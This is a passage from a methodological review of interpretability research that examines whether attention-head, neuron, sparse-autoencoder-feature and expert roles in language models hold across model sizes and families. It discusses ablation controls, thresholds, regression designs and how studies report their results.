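Here *m* is the intact model's performance, $m_\emptyset$ is its performance on fully altered inputs, and $m_C$ is its performance with only the circuit intact. A value of 1 means the circuit does the other task as well as the whole model. The medians were 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 when the tasks were of different kinds. Circuits transfer better between tasks of the same kind, but a typical formal circuit still recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task.

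The two studies measured different things, so together they don't establish that the division strengthens somewhere between 8 and 24 billion parameters. Han and colleagues counted the units inside feed-forward layers. Hanna and colleagues also analyzed "neurons", but they used the word for the individual entries in the vectors that heads and feed-forward layers write to the residual stream.

The studies also kept different proportions of the model. Hanna and colleagues' main circuits averaged between 0.7% and 3% of all connections, depending on the task. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from the top 0.05% of neurons to the top 5%, the ratio of overlaps fell from 5.4 to 1.4, leaving only a slight division in the same models.

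### Learned features depend on the size of the dictionary

The number of neurons is at least a fact about the model. The number of learned features is not, because researchers set it when they train a sparse autoencoder. In symbols, the autoencoder turns an activation vector *x* of length *d* into a longer list *z* of *n* features, and back into an approximation of *x*:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

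The matrices *W* and the vectors *b* are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The full set of features, called the dictionary, has size $n = \gamma d$, where the expansion factor *γ* is greater than 1. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a variant of the method to a transformer trained on brain recordings, keeping only the *k* most active features for each input.

This limit explains why a larger dictionary tends to contain narrower features. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for French and another for nouns, so describing a French noun takes both. A larger dictionary has room for a "French noun" feature, which describes the same token alone and leaves room for another active feature. The French feature has then split into several. Barez and colleagues list feature splitting among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders, alongside dead features, duplicates,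 and features that change with the autoencoder's seed.

Feature splitting can make models of different sizes look different even when they represent the same things. Researchers often use the same expansion factor for each model, which gives the larger model a bigger dictionary because its residual stream is wider. With a factor of 32, the dictionary for one layer has 24,576 features in Pythia-160M and 131,072 in Pythia-6.9B. The larger model's features may then look more specialised only because there are more of them. Using 24,576 features for both would reduce the larger model's expansion factor to 6 and might force its features to be broader.

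Both choices can bias the comparison, so it needs several dictionary sizes for each model. If the larger model has narrower features at every dictionary size, the difference is more likely to come from the model. This problem doesn't affect the splitting that Gurnee and colleagues saw in Pythia's neurons as models grew, because they probed the neurons directly, without a dictionary.

#### Features in untrained networks

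A feature can also look meaningful in an untrained network. Researchers often score features with an automated test in which one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it, and a second uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores do not distinguish trained transformers from ones with random weights.

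An untrained transformer still receives real text, and each token enters as its own vector. The random layers scramble these vectors but do not erase the differences between them. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds only to the word "river", and the description "the word river" will predict its activity very well. This feature reflects the input text rather than anything the network has learned.

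The best-matched features in the comparison of Mamba and Pythia were mostly of this simple kind. To show that training produced a match, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with an untrained model and see how far the match falls. Ablation can also help, because removing a feature that a trained model uses should change its predictions in a specific way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines.

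### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router decides which experts process each token. It gives every expert in the layer a score, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here *T(x)* is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is expert *i*'s output, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives that output. The router's choices show which tokens each expert receives, so this kind of specialisation is easy to measure. They do not show what the expert does with those tokens, just as attention patterns do not show what a head does with the tokens it attends to.

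*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures both. It groups tokens into clusters and scores each expert by how much the mix of clusters it receives differs from the average for its layer, so an expert with a typical mix scores zero. It then repeats the measurement on the tokens whose logits the expert's output raises. An expert on a broad topic should score highly on both measures, even with few clusters. The study used a million tokens and between 10 and 5,000 clusters.

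At the finest setting, the number of experts can affect the score by itself. With 5,000 equal clusters, each contains 200 tokens. If a layer sends each token to 8 of 64 experts at random, each expert gets about 25 tokens from each cluster, and that number typically varies by 19% between clusters. With 8 of 128 experts, it gets about 12.5, and the variation is 27%. Experts in the larger layer would therefore look more specialised even though the routing was random. With only 10 clusters, the variation is close to 1% in both cases.

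*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared two model families by measuring whether experts received more weight on Hebrew or on English text. In a Qwen base model, 56.2% of experts received more weight on one language (44 on English and 28 on Hebrew), compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The models differ in many ways besides their experts, so the difference cannot be attributed to size or expert count.

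The study's method also makes the figures hard to interpret. The study averaged the preferences of experts with the same number across all the layers that have experts. Expert numbers are as arbitrary as head numbers, so expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in the next. If one strongly prefers Hebrew and the other English, the average is near zero and the study counts them as neutral. Averaging over more layers cancels more preferences, so a deeper model will tend to look less specialised.

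Ablation gives some evidence that small groups of experts matter for particular facts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) used a statistical test to find the experts involved in answering each question, then compared ablating them with ablating random sets of the same size. Allowing more than 25 experts per question hardly changed the results. Only 6.4% of questions had more than 65 candidate experts.

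Changing the number of experts directly is the best test of how it affects specialisation. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) did this for a model that chooses actions instead of words. Average performance was 0.67 when the model was trained with three experts, 0.86 with five and 0.77 with eight. Only four or five of the eight experts were in active use, so the extra experts did not divide the work more finely, unlike the extra features in a larger dictionary. The tasks may have been too few to occupy eight experts, and the researchers expect that more varied data could change the result. A language model learns from far more varied data, so this test is weak evidence of how its experts would divide the work.

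### Similarities to attention heads, and differences

As with heads, individual components vary more between models than how tasks are divided among them. Han and colleagues could not match neurons between their six models, but the pattern of which tasks share neurons was similar in all six, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. Likewise, different Pythia models perform IOI in similar steps with different heads. Both results fit weak universality better than strong universality.

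Heads seem to serve more tasks than neurons do. Removing the retrieval heads for one task usually damages others, whereas the neurons Han and colleagues studied had little effect outside their own domain. Model size probably doesn't explain this difference, because Li and Subramani found it within models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. A head is a much larger unit than a neuron, so it has more room for several functions. The comparison is missing for experts, which are larger still. Xu's results for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, cover only its attention heads.

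The number of components with a given role may also grow differently with model size for different kinds of component. In Pythia, induction head counts fit a constant share of all heads about as well as they fit a constant number. In GPT-2, the number of universal neurons looks closer to constant, though there are only two sizes to compare. If that holds in larger models, a neuron picked at random from a frontier model will almost never have a counterpart in the next frontier model, even if all the universal neurons are still there.

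## What pattern of results would support a general claim?

Finding the same kind of head in several models may show only that the role exists in more than one model, or it may help support the much stronger claim that the models run the same algorithm.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Presence: other models have the role | The same functional test in each model, with a threshold above what chance would produce |
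| Need: other models rely on it | Ablation that does more damage than ablating random components, on a task the model can do |
| Stable share: it takes a constant fraction of components | A test of every component, in models with very different numbers of them |
| Stable depth: it sits at the same relative depth | Its location in several seeds at each size |
| Shared algorithm: the same sequence of steps uses it | Tests of what the component receives and what later components do with its output, in each model |

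The claims get stronger down the table, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, two models could run the same algorithm with heads at different depths.

Presence does not imply need. In the comparison of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE on four tasks, Xu sorts groups of heads by what happens after ablation:

- A primary cause has the largest effect of any group tested for that model and task, and at least three times the effect of random heads.
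- A secondary cause is equally specific, but another group has a larger effect.
- A correlate has the expected attention pattern but little or no effect.
- An interferer makes the model worse at the task, so ablating it helps.
- A null has an effect within about one standard deviation of the random one.

All five outcomes occurred, although only one case was clearly an interferer. The boundaries between the outcomes are loose. Xu lists OLMo's name movers as a secondary cause even though their effect is only 1.8 times the random baseline, and a correlate is hard to tell from a null. Still, a head that passes an attention test can be any of the five, so a count of passing heads supports at most a claim of presence.

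Claims about depth need to use relative depth rather than layer numbers. Venkatesh reports that the most important Pythia head for IOI moves deeper with size, from layer 8 to 12 to 16. These models have 12, 24 and 32 layers, so the relative depths are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.50. In Qwen2.5, the most important head is in layer 23 of 24 in the smallest model and in layer 0 in both larger ones. In both families, the head's relative depth changes across the three sizes but never increases with size.

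The claim that models share an algorithm is the hardest to support because it concerns the links between components. A path cut is one way to test a link. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used one on IOI, removing the output of one group of heads from the input of selected later heads while every other component still received it. If the later heads then behave differently, they depend on that output. Researchers would have to find the same dependence in each model to claim a shared algorithm.

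### Reading the pattern

Most patterns of results have more than one explanation. For each of six common patterns, the table gives the best explanation, the main alternative, and a test that would distinguish them.

| Pattern | Best explanation | Main rival | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and needed at every size where the model solves the task | The role is general within the families tested | The components do work that every task needs | Ablate them on unrelated tasks |
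| Absent only where the model lacks task competence | The role is untestable in those models | The models fail because they are too small to form the role | Train the small models longer, or use an easier version of the task |
| Spread over more components as size grows | More components share the job | More components pass the threshold by chance | Ablate them in groups, against random groups of the same size |
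| Present in one family only | The family's design or training produces it | One unusual training run, or prompts that suit one tokeniser | Repeat with other seeds and matched prompts, then train models that differ only in design |
| Same label but wider scope in larger models | Larger models form more general components | Larger models offer more components to choose from | Give equal random samples of components the same wide set of inputs |
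| Strong in small models and gone in large ones | The role is size-bound | It has spread below the threshold, or other components hide its loss | Lower the threshold, ablate in groups and stop other components from compensating |

Gupta and colleagues provide an example of the last pattern in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six preferred the right name on at least 99% of IOI prompts. Copy-suppression heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, or 25% of the final lead. In Pythia-12B, they lowered it by 0.2 logits, or 5%.

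The researchers counted exactly two copy-suppression heads in every model. That is 0.5% of the heads in Pythia-410M but 0.14% of those in Pythia-12B, so the larger model may have other suppressing heads that the count leaves out. A second measurement, which does not depend on choosing heads, supports a real decline. When the researchers read off the answer after each layer, the four smaller models favoured the right name too strongly partway through and then corrected this. The two largest favoured it most strongly at the output, so they had no overshoot to correct. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the overshoot depends on how one reads the intermediate layers. Including every head that passes a functional test for copy suppression would settle the question more directly.

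The same study shows how compensation can produce a false trend in need. Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. They split the result into parts that add up exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

*D* is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and *H* is the resulting fall in the correct name's lead. *R* is the part restored because copy-suppression heads subtract less, *B* is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and *N* comes from the final normalisation. Ablating ten heads gives a different *D* in different models, so the researchers adjusted the ablations until *D* was about 0.8 logits in each. They then repeated the ablations while holding the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs.

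| Model | Heads in model | Contribution removed (*D*) | Fall in lead (*H*) | Fall with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 1,440 | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

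(A negative fall means that the lead grew. In Pythia-1.4B, blocking compensation also reduced *D* to 0.707.)

With compensation blocked, ablating the retrieval heads clearly damaged performance in all six models. Retrieval heads therefore contribute to the answer at every size, but the models differ in how well their other components make up for the loss. An ordinary ablation study, which doesn't block compensation, would have wrongly suggested that only the larger models need retrieval heads.

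Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference in compensation to model size, but the number of layers and heads fits their results at least as well. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers of 16 heads, and their falls in lead differ by only 0.04. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and their falls differ by 0.09. The difference between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, which have different layouts, is 0.50. These differences could also be due to chance, since there is only one training run per model.

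### A design that crosses size, family and seed

To separate these explanations, a study would ideally test each role at the same sizes in several families, with several seeds for each combination. Four sizes, three families and three seeds would take 36 training runs. Trott's experiment also had 36 models, but they all came from one family. At least two sizes in each family should share a layout, so that the number of parameters grows while the number of heads stays fixed. Comparing them would also show whether attention patterns follow the layout, as Chen and colleagues suggest for two sizes of Qwen3.

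Leaving out models that cannot do the task can unbalance the design. If one family fails the task at its two smallest sizes, its average will come only from larger models, so a comparison of family averages will partly be a comparison of sizes.

A study should set the threshold for counting a role as present by running a null test in each model, with as many scores as the model has heads. A fixed threshold is suitable only if the measure's chance distribution is the same at every model size.

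To test whether a model needs a group of heads, researchers can compare ablating the group with ablating random other heads from the same layers, but this matched control is impossible when the group is too large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined a group of 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads. The group included more than half the heads in 17 layers, which left too few others in those layers for a control. If the group is too small, the ablation may be incomplete. When the study ablated only the five heads with the strongest induction attention in each model, the loss of induction ability ranged from 3.6% to 63.7%. Researchers who ablate the same number of heads in every model could therefore mistake an incomplete ablation for evidence that the role matters less in some models.

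An ablation is easier to interpret if researchers also remove every head in the affected layers and measure the effect on ordinary text. Xu did both with the 51-million-parameter model whose recall of code words depends on four first-layer heads. Accuracy was 15% without these four and 13% without any of the layer's 16 heads, so the other 12 added little to this task. Removing the four heads raised loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.82, while removing all 16 raised it to 3.96, so the four were much more specific to the task than the layer as a whole.

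In every seed, the control heads must also come from the same layers as the heads being tested. Xu removed the heads at the same first-layer positions as these four in a model trained from another seed, and accuracy fell from 53% to 25%. Removing that model's own four heads, which are in its last two layers, lowered accuracy about as much. Xu concludes that the two models share the first-layer heads. But head numbers are arbitrary, and the only random control for the second model came from its last two layers. Removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy as much.

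### Separating size from family

Once the measurements exist, a regression can estimate how a role's strength changes with size while allowing each family its own level:

$$y_{fsr} = \alpha_f + \beta \log_2 N_{fs} + u_{fs} + \varepsilon_{fsr}$$

Here $y_{fsr}$ is the role's strength in family *f*, size *s* and seed *r*, and $N_{fs}$ is the number of parameters. $\alpha_f$ is the family's level, and $\beta$ is the change in strength each time the number of parameters doubles. $u_{fs}$ is a deviation that all runs of one size in one family share, perhaps because of their number of heads, and $\varepsilon_{fsr}$ is the remaining variation between runs.

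The following data are invented to show why the family term matters. Each entry gives a role's strength, with the model's size in brackets.

| Invented family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 (100M) | 0.23 (200M) | 0.21 (400M) |
| B | 0.41 (400M) | 0.38 (800M) | 0.39 (1.6B) |
| C | 0.59 (1.6B) | 0.62 (3.2B) | 0.60 (6.4B) |

A single line through all nine points rises by 0.078 per doubling and explains 79% of the variation. The standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.001. A researcher who plotted these points without marking the families would probably report that the role strengthens with size.

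When each family has its own intercept, the slope is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.018. The pooled trend exists only because the families with larger models have higher scores. The difference between families is visible at the two sizes that appear in more than one family. At 400 million parameters, for example, family A scores 0.21 and family B scores 0.41.

The family term can also remove a real effect. If each family had only one size, a regression could not separate the effect of size from the effect of family. Even with several sizes per family, a role that strengthens with size in one family and weakens in another can have an average slope near zero, so a study should report the slope within each family as well as $\beta$.

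Trott fitted a regression of this general kind to the 36 Pythia models. The peak of previous-token attention rose by 0.07 for each unit of log parameters, with a standard error of 0.01. Trott's model gives each seed its own baseline, but it has no term for a deviation shared by all nine runs of one size. There are 36 runs but only four sizes, and running more seeds does not add sizes. With *R* seeds for each combination of size and family, the standard error of the slope is

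$$SE(\beta) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / R}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}}$$

where *x* is log model size, measured from the family's average, and the sum has one term for each combination. If the shared deviations are as large as the differences between seeds, a regression that treats nine seeds per size as independent evidence will understate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. Trott's trend in peak attention would probably survive that correction, since it is seven times its standard error, but the number of heads could still explain it.

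### How little three sizes prove

Many comparisons of size use three models. Three independent values can come in six orders, one of which rises from the smallest model to the largest. A role with no relation to size will therefore appear to grow steadily in one study out of six, and to either grow or shrink steadily in one out of three.

A researcher who tracks 20 unrelated roles across three model sizes should expect about three to rise with each increase in size by chance, and has a 97% chance of seeing at least one. Even a strong linear correlation is weak evidence of a trend, because with three points it must exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. Venkatesh's layer numbers of 8, 12 and 16 correlate perfectly with model order, but the trend disappears when each is divided by the number of layers in its model.

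Scores are much less likely to rise steadily with model size by chance when more sizes are tested. The probability is 1 in 24 for four sizes and 1 in 120 for five. Testing three sizes in each of three model families also helps, since scores would rise steadily in all three families by chance only 1 time in 216. This calculation assumes that the families are independent and that nothing else pushes scores up with size. The top score across all heads violates the second assumption, because larger models usually have more heads, which raises the expected maximum.

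### Predicting a model before examining it

A trend may fit the models a researcher has already studied because the researcher chose the threshold, the measure of size or the shape of the curve after seeing the results. With only three sizes, for example, a parabola can always be drawn through every point. A researcher who fixes the method before testing a prediction on a new model can't adjust these choices to fit the result.

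The number of retrieval heads in the Pythia models shows how this works. Gupta and colleagues found 98 in Pythia-410M, 27 in Pythia-1B and 105 in Pythia-1.4B. These counts look erratic, but they add up to 230 of the models' 896 heads, or 25.7%. Applying that share to the three larger models gives predictions to compare with the counts in the study:

| Model | Heads in model | Predicted retrieval heads | Retrieval heads found |
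|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 263 | 283 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 263 | 266 |
| Pythia-12B | 1,440 | 370 | 389 |

The predictions are within 7% of the actual counts. If the number of heads stayed constant, each model would have about 77, and if it grew in proportion to parameters, Pythia-12B would have more than 900. The test can therefore distinguish a constant share of heads from both alternatives. All six counts were available at once, so this was not a true forecast.

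A correct prediction does not show that the test measures a role. A head counts as a retrieval head if it scores at least 0.1. It gets half a point on a prompt when its strongest attention from the final position falls on the right name and the model predicts that name. It gets the other half when its strongest attention from the repeated name falls on that name's first appearance. On the 14-token sentence about John and Mary, a head whose strongest attention fell on a random token would score up to about 0.086:

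$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{14} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{10} \approx 0.086$$

Many heads could pass a threshold of 0.1 because of an unrelated bias toward certain positions. The stable share might then reflect how attention is distributed over short sentences rather than how many heads retrieve names. Repeating the count with a threshold set by a null test would show whether the share is still stable.

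A successful prediction supports different claims depending on which data the researcher held out. Gupta and colleagues chose their heads on 1,000 prompts and ran some of their main tests on 2,000 others, built from the same 30 templates. This guards against choosing heads that only suit particular prompts, but doesn't test whether the results hold in new models. Predicting the result for a new size tests whether a trend continues within a family. In the invented data, the average of family C's two smaller models predicts 0.605 for its largest model, while a line through the other eight points predicts 0.66. The actual value is 0.60, so this test correctly favours the family average over the pooled trend.

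Predicting results for a new model family is harder. A regression that fits a separate level for each family has no estimate of the level for a family outside its data, so it can predict only how strength will change with size. To predict the level, researchers need to explain why families differ, for example by a feature of their design.

Xu's hypothesis about mixture-of-experts models gives such a reason. It predicts that previous-token heads will matter most on greater-than, successor and variable-binding tasks in other mixture-of-experts models with about a billion active parameters. Xu also predicts the same pattern in a mixture-of-experts model trained on Pythia's data, but not in a second dense model trained on OLMo's data. Testing those two models would help show whether the pattern comes from the architecture or the training data.

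The hypothesis makes an exception for tasks whose structure directly calls for a different kind of attention, which is how Xu accounts for IOI. Anyone testing it should list the exempt tasks beforehand, or the exception could excuse any failure. Xu suggests testing Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX, but these use about 13 and 36 billion parameters per token, far more than OLMoE. If the prediction failed in them, their size would explain the failure as well as a false hypothesis would.

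### Counting evidence when models are related

If a role depends on something that a whole family shares, such as its training data, it will appear in every model of that family. Finding it in nine Pythia models is therefore much weaker evidence about language models in general than finding it in nine unrelated ones. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and results within a family have correlation *ρ*, they are worth roughly

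$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With *ρ* = 0.8, nine models from three families count as about 3.5, and nine from one family as about 1.2. The formula applies to questions such as how common a role is, not to the effect of size, for which related models are an advantage.

Testing a fine-tuned or briefly retrained model is close to measuring the original a second time. Maiorca and colleagues found that attention profiles agreed most between a model and another trained from it, and least between unrelated models. In Xu's GPT-2-style model, the same five induction heads passed the threshold before and after training on about half a billion more tokens from a different collection of web text. Model families with different names can also share training data. Gupta and colleagues checked their Pythia results in the OPT family, which is a useful replication, but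 OPT's training data includes part of the Pile, the collection used for Pythia.

Comparing models in pairs can make a small sample look large. Trott's 36 models form 630 pairs, and an ordinary regression on the correlation between each pair treats them as 630 independent observations. But each model appears in 35 pairs, so one unusual run affects 35 results at once. Resampling whole models instead of pairs would give more realistic standard errors.

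Biologists who compare species have a similar problem and use family trees to correct for shared ancestry. Trott proposes a "phylogeny" of language models that would predict which pairs share mechanisms and in what respects. It could begin with facts that developers already publish, such as which model a new one was trained from, and would help researchers choose a held-out model that is only distantly related to the rest.

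Most large models are trained only once. Trott accepts that this makes generalisation hard to study, and adds that the available models are not a representative sample, since they reflect particular research and commercial interests. Researchers can still compare runs with different seeds in Pythia's smaller models, and not every question requires multiple seeds. Checkpoints from one run can't replace these comparisons, because they show only whether a role lasts within that run.

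When seeds are missing, a study can at least report how much seeds would have to vary to explain its result. With one run at each of two sizes, a difference *d* is at least two standard errors only if the standard deviation between seeds is below

$$\frac{d}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

The fall in copy suppression from 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M to 0.2 in Pythia-12B meets this condition if copy suppression varies between seeds by less than about 0.32 logits. Researchers could measure that variation with little compute in the nine seeds of Pythia-410M. They would then have to assume that Pythia-12B varies no more, which is uncertain because deeper models have differed more between seeds. Doubling the measured value before applying the formula would be a reasonable precaution.

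## How are size-dependent results reported, and what do the reports leave out?

Interpretability researchers have no standard way of reporting how a role changes with model size. Most papers show a heatmap of one model and put the rest in an appendix, count the heads above a threshold, plot results against depth, or report a correlation with the number of parameters. These reports often omit the information needed to distinguish a role that depends on model size from an artefact of scale.

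Even the word "family" can mislead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that most research has covered only three model families: image networks, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. By that definition, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama all belong to one family. A paper that claims to cover several families therefore needs to name them.

### One heatmap in the text, five in the appendix

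In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that support eight functions, such as retrieval, inference and arithmetic, in two sizes each of Llama, Qwen and Yi. They gave each model short questions labelled by function and trained a classifier to recognise the function from the heads' outputs. They measured a head's importance for a function by its contribution to the classifier's score for that function.

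The main text shows a heatmap of these scores by layer and head number for Llama 3.1-8B, and an appendix shows heatmaps for the other five models. A few heads stand out in each heatmap. Ma and colleagues call this sparsity universal and say that models of the same family have similar patterns.

Readers can check these claims only by eye. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so only differences between layers are meaningful. The colour scale also affects how sparse a heatmap looks. If the strongest colour represents the model's highest score, one extreme head will make all the others look pale.

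Another appendix lists how many heads each model has for each function, so the claim about families can be checked numerically. If models in the same family are alike, functions with many heads in one should have many in the other. Across the eight functions, the shares of heads have a correlation of 0.59 between the two Llama models, −0.30 between the two Qwen models and −0.37 between the two Yi models. Llama 3.1-8B correlates more strongly with Qwen3-8B (0.73) than with the smaller Llama model. These results do not support the claim, though eight functions are too few for precise correlations and the check does not account for where the heads are.

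The ablation results vary too. Removing the heads for a function usually changed many more answers than removing the same number of random heads. But in Llama 3.2-3B, 80% of arithmetic answers stayed essentially the same when the arithmetic heads were removed, compared with 70% when random heads were removed. In Qwen3-8B, only about a fifth of logical-reasoning answers stayed the same, whether the logical-reasoning heads or random heads were removed. Ma and colleagues give no error bars, saying their experiment does not need them, so readers cannot tell whether these exceptions are due to chance.

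### Counts can rise while shares fall

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models problems such as "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is". They sorted heads into three roles. Splitting heads attend to the commas between statements, transmission heads gather information within a statement, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the words "True" and "False". The paper gives the number of heads with a role but not their share of the model:

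| Order of the prompt | Model | Heads with a role | Heads in model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | Qwen3-8B | 370 | 1,152 | 32.1% |
| Facts first | Qwen3-14B | 473 | 1,600 | 29.6% |
| Facts last | Qwen3-8B | 397 | 1,152 | 34.5% |
| Facts last | Qwen3-14B | 512 | 1,600 | 32.0% |

(The totals come from Qwen's configuration file for the 8B model, which lists 36 layers of 32 query heads, and from the page for *Qwen3 14B Instruct*, a modified version of the 14B model, which lists 40 layers of 40.)

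The larger model has about 28% more heads with a role but 39% more heads overall. An author could therefore report that specialisation grows with size by citing the number of heads with a role, or that it shrinks by citing their share of all heads.

Neither conclusion would be safe, because the selection method partly determines the count. Chen and colleagues selected the heads with the largest effects in the whole model and the top heads from each layer, then gave each selected head the role that fitted it best. Because every layer contributes heads, a model with more layers automatically contributes more of them. The method also has no label for a head without a role, so almost any model would appear to have heads for the three roles. This weakens the paper's evidence that the same roles exist in Qwen3, Llama and Mistral.

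The order of information in the prompt can affect the number of splitting heads more than model size does. With the facts first, the 8B model has 66 splitting heads and the 14B model has 87. With the facts last, the 14B model has 170.

Changing the threshold can even reverse a comparison within one model. In Llama 3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues found that 6.45% of heads score above 0.01 for retrieval, the highest share of the eight functions, and 3.42% for inference, the lowest. Their main counts instead include every head before the "elbow", the point where the curve of ranked scores flattens. By that measure, inference has more heads (13.6%) than retrieval (11.5%).

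Random scores have an elbow as well. A common way to find it is to scale both axes from 0 to 1 and take the point furthest below a straight line between the ends of the curve. If the scores of *n* heads are random draws from an exponential distribution, where higher scores are increasingly rare, the share of heads before the elbow is about

$$\frac{1}{\ln n}$$

The formula gives 15.4% for the 672 heads of Llama 3.2-3B and 14.4% for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1-8B. The actual shares, averaged over the eight functions, are 11.6% and 10.1%. Ma and colleagues do not say how they located the elbow, so the formula may not match their method. But it shows that the two models could have similar shares, with a slightly lower one in the larger model, even without any specialised heads. Running the same procedure on a classifier trained with shuffled labels would provide a proper baseline.

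### Depth and parameter count

Comparisons by relative depth work only if researchers divide all the models at the same relative depths. When Chen and colleagues summarise their patching results by stage, the "late" stage begins at layer 24 in Qwen3 and Mistral and at layer 16 in Llama, so it covers the last 25% of Mistral, 33% of Qwen3-8B, 40% of Qwen3-14B and 50% of Llama. They moved Llama's boundaries to match where its activity occurs, which makes the stages look more alike across models. This problem does not affect their main evidence that the models process facts, expressions and the question in the same order, because that evidence comes from plots of every layer.

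A correlation with model size depends on whether researchers measure size by the number of parameters or its logarithm. Suppose the circuits for a task have 10, 12, 11, 13, 12 and 20 components in the six Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The correlation is 0.92 with the number of parameters and 0.74 with its logarithm. With six models, only the first is statistically significant. The first correlation is higher because the largest model is so far from the others in number of parameters that it dominates the result. Without that model, the correlation with the number of parameters falls to 0.64. Readers could see this from a plot of all six points but not from the coefficient alone.

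### What does a correlation of 0.99 compare?

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, studied four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave every head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and fitted all the gates together to a task. They then continued the fit in two ways, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and interferes if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head is irrelevant.

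Nam and colleagues compared the scores of every pair of models on three tasks, which gave 54 correlations with an average of 0.992 and a minimum of 0.949. They present these correlations as evidence that the *distribution* of scores is similar. The 1B, 3B and 8B models have 512, 672 and 1,024 heads, and the paper does not describe any way of pairing them, so the researchers probably compared distributions rather than individual heads. If so, the correlations don't show that each head has a counterpart in the other models.

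Correlations between distributions can be high even when the distributions differ. The paper plots each distribution as a cumulative curve, which shows what share of heads score at or below each value. Suppose half the heads in one model score 0, a fifth do in another, and the remaining scores in both models are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both curves are straight lines, so their correlation is exactly 1, but 25% of heads score above 0.5 in the first model and 40% do in the second.

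The study's ten random seeds are ten fits of the gates to the same trained model, not ten training runs. On a grammar task, 68.5% of heads in the 8B model facilitated the task in at least one fit, but only 1.4% did so in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. If so, one fit is not enough to establish a head's role, even within one model.

On common-sense questions, 18.7% of heads in the 8B model facilitated the task in every repeated fit, compared with 3.0–4.5% in the other three models. The correlations don't show this difference. The training methods also differed, so size may not be the cause. According to the paper, the developers trained the 1B model to imitate the 8B one and the 3B model to imitate a 70B one, a method called distillation. The fourth model is an instruction-tuned version of the 3B one.

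### "Consistent" across what?

Researchers use the word "consistent" for very different amounts of evidence. Tigges and colleagues use it in their title for one model family, Nam and colleagues for four closely related models, and Ma and colleagues for two sizes in each of three families. *Head Pursuit* reports consistent patterns of specialisation across text-only models and models that also process images.

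Studies also differ in what they report as staying the same across models, which is mainly the steps of an algorithm for Tigges and colleagues, the distribution of scores for Nam and colleagues, and sparsity for Ma and colleagues. A sentence such as "the share of heads above the threshold was 9–12% in six models from three families" would be more informative than "head roles are consistent across models".

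Barez and colleagues follow a better convention when they compare types of sparse autoencoder. Their table lists each experiment's conditions next to its finding, and they advise readers to treat the findings as references rather than established rules.

### A "phase transition" between two of three sizes

Venkatesh reports a discrete phase transition in how Qwen2.5 models recall facts. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer (layer 0) lowers accuracy by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. The most important head is in layer 4 of the 0.5B model and in layer 0 of the other two.

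The difference between the smallest model and the others is large, but these results do not show that it arises suddenly. It could develop gradually between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The position of the most important head cannot distinguish sudden from gradual change, because it switches abruptly when one head overtakes another, even if the importance of both changes slowly.

Three models also make a single switch likely by chance. If the most important head of each model were equally likely to be in layer 0 or elsewhere, the probability that *n* models in order of size would show exactly one switch is

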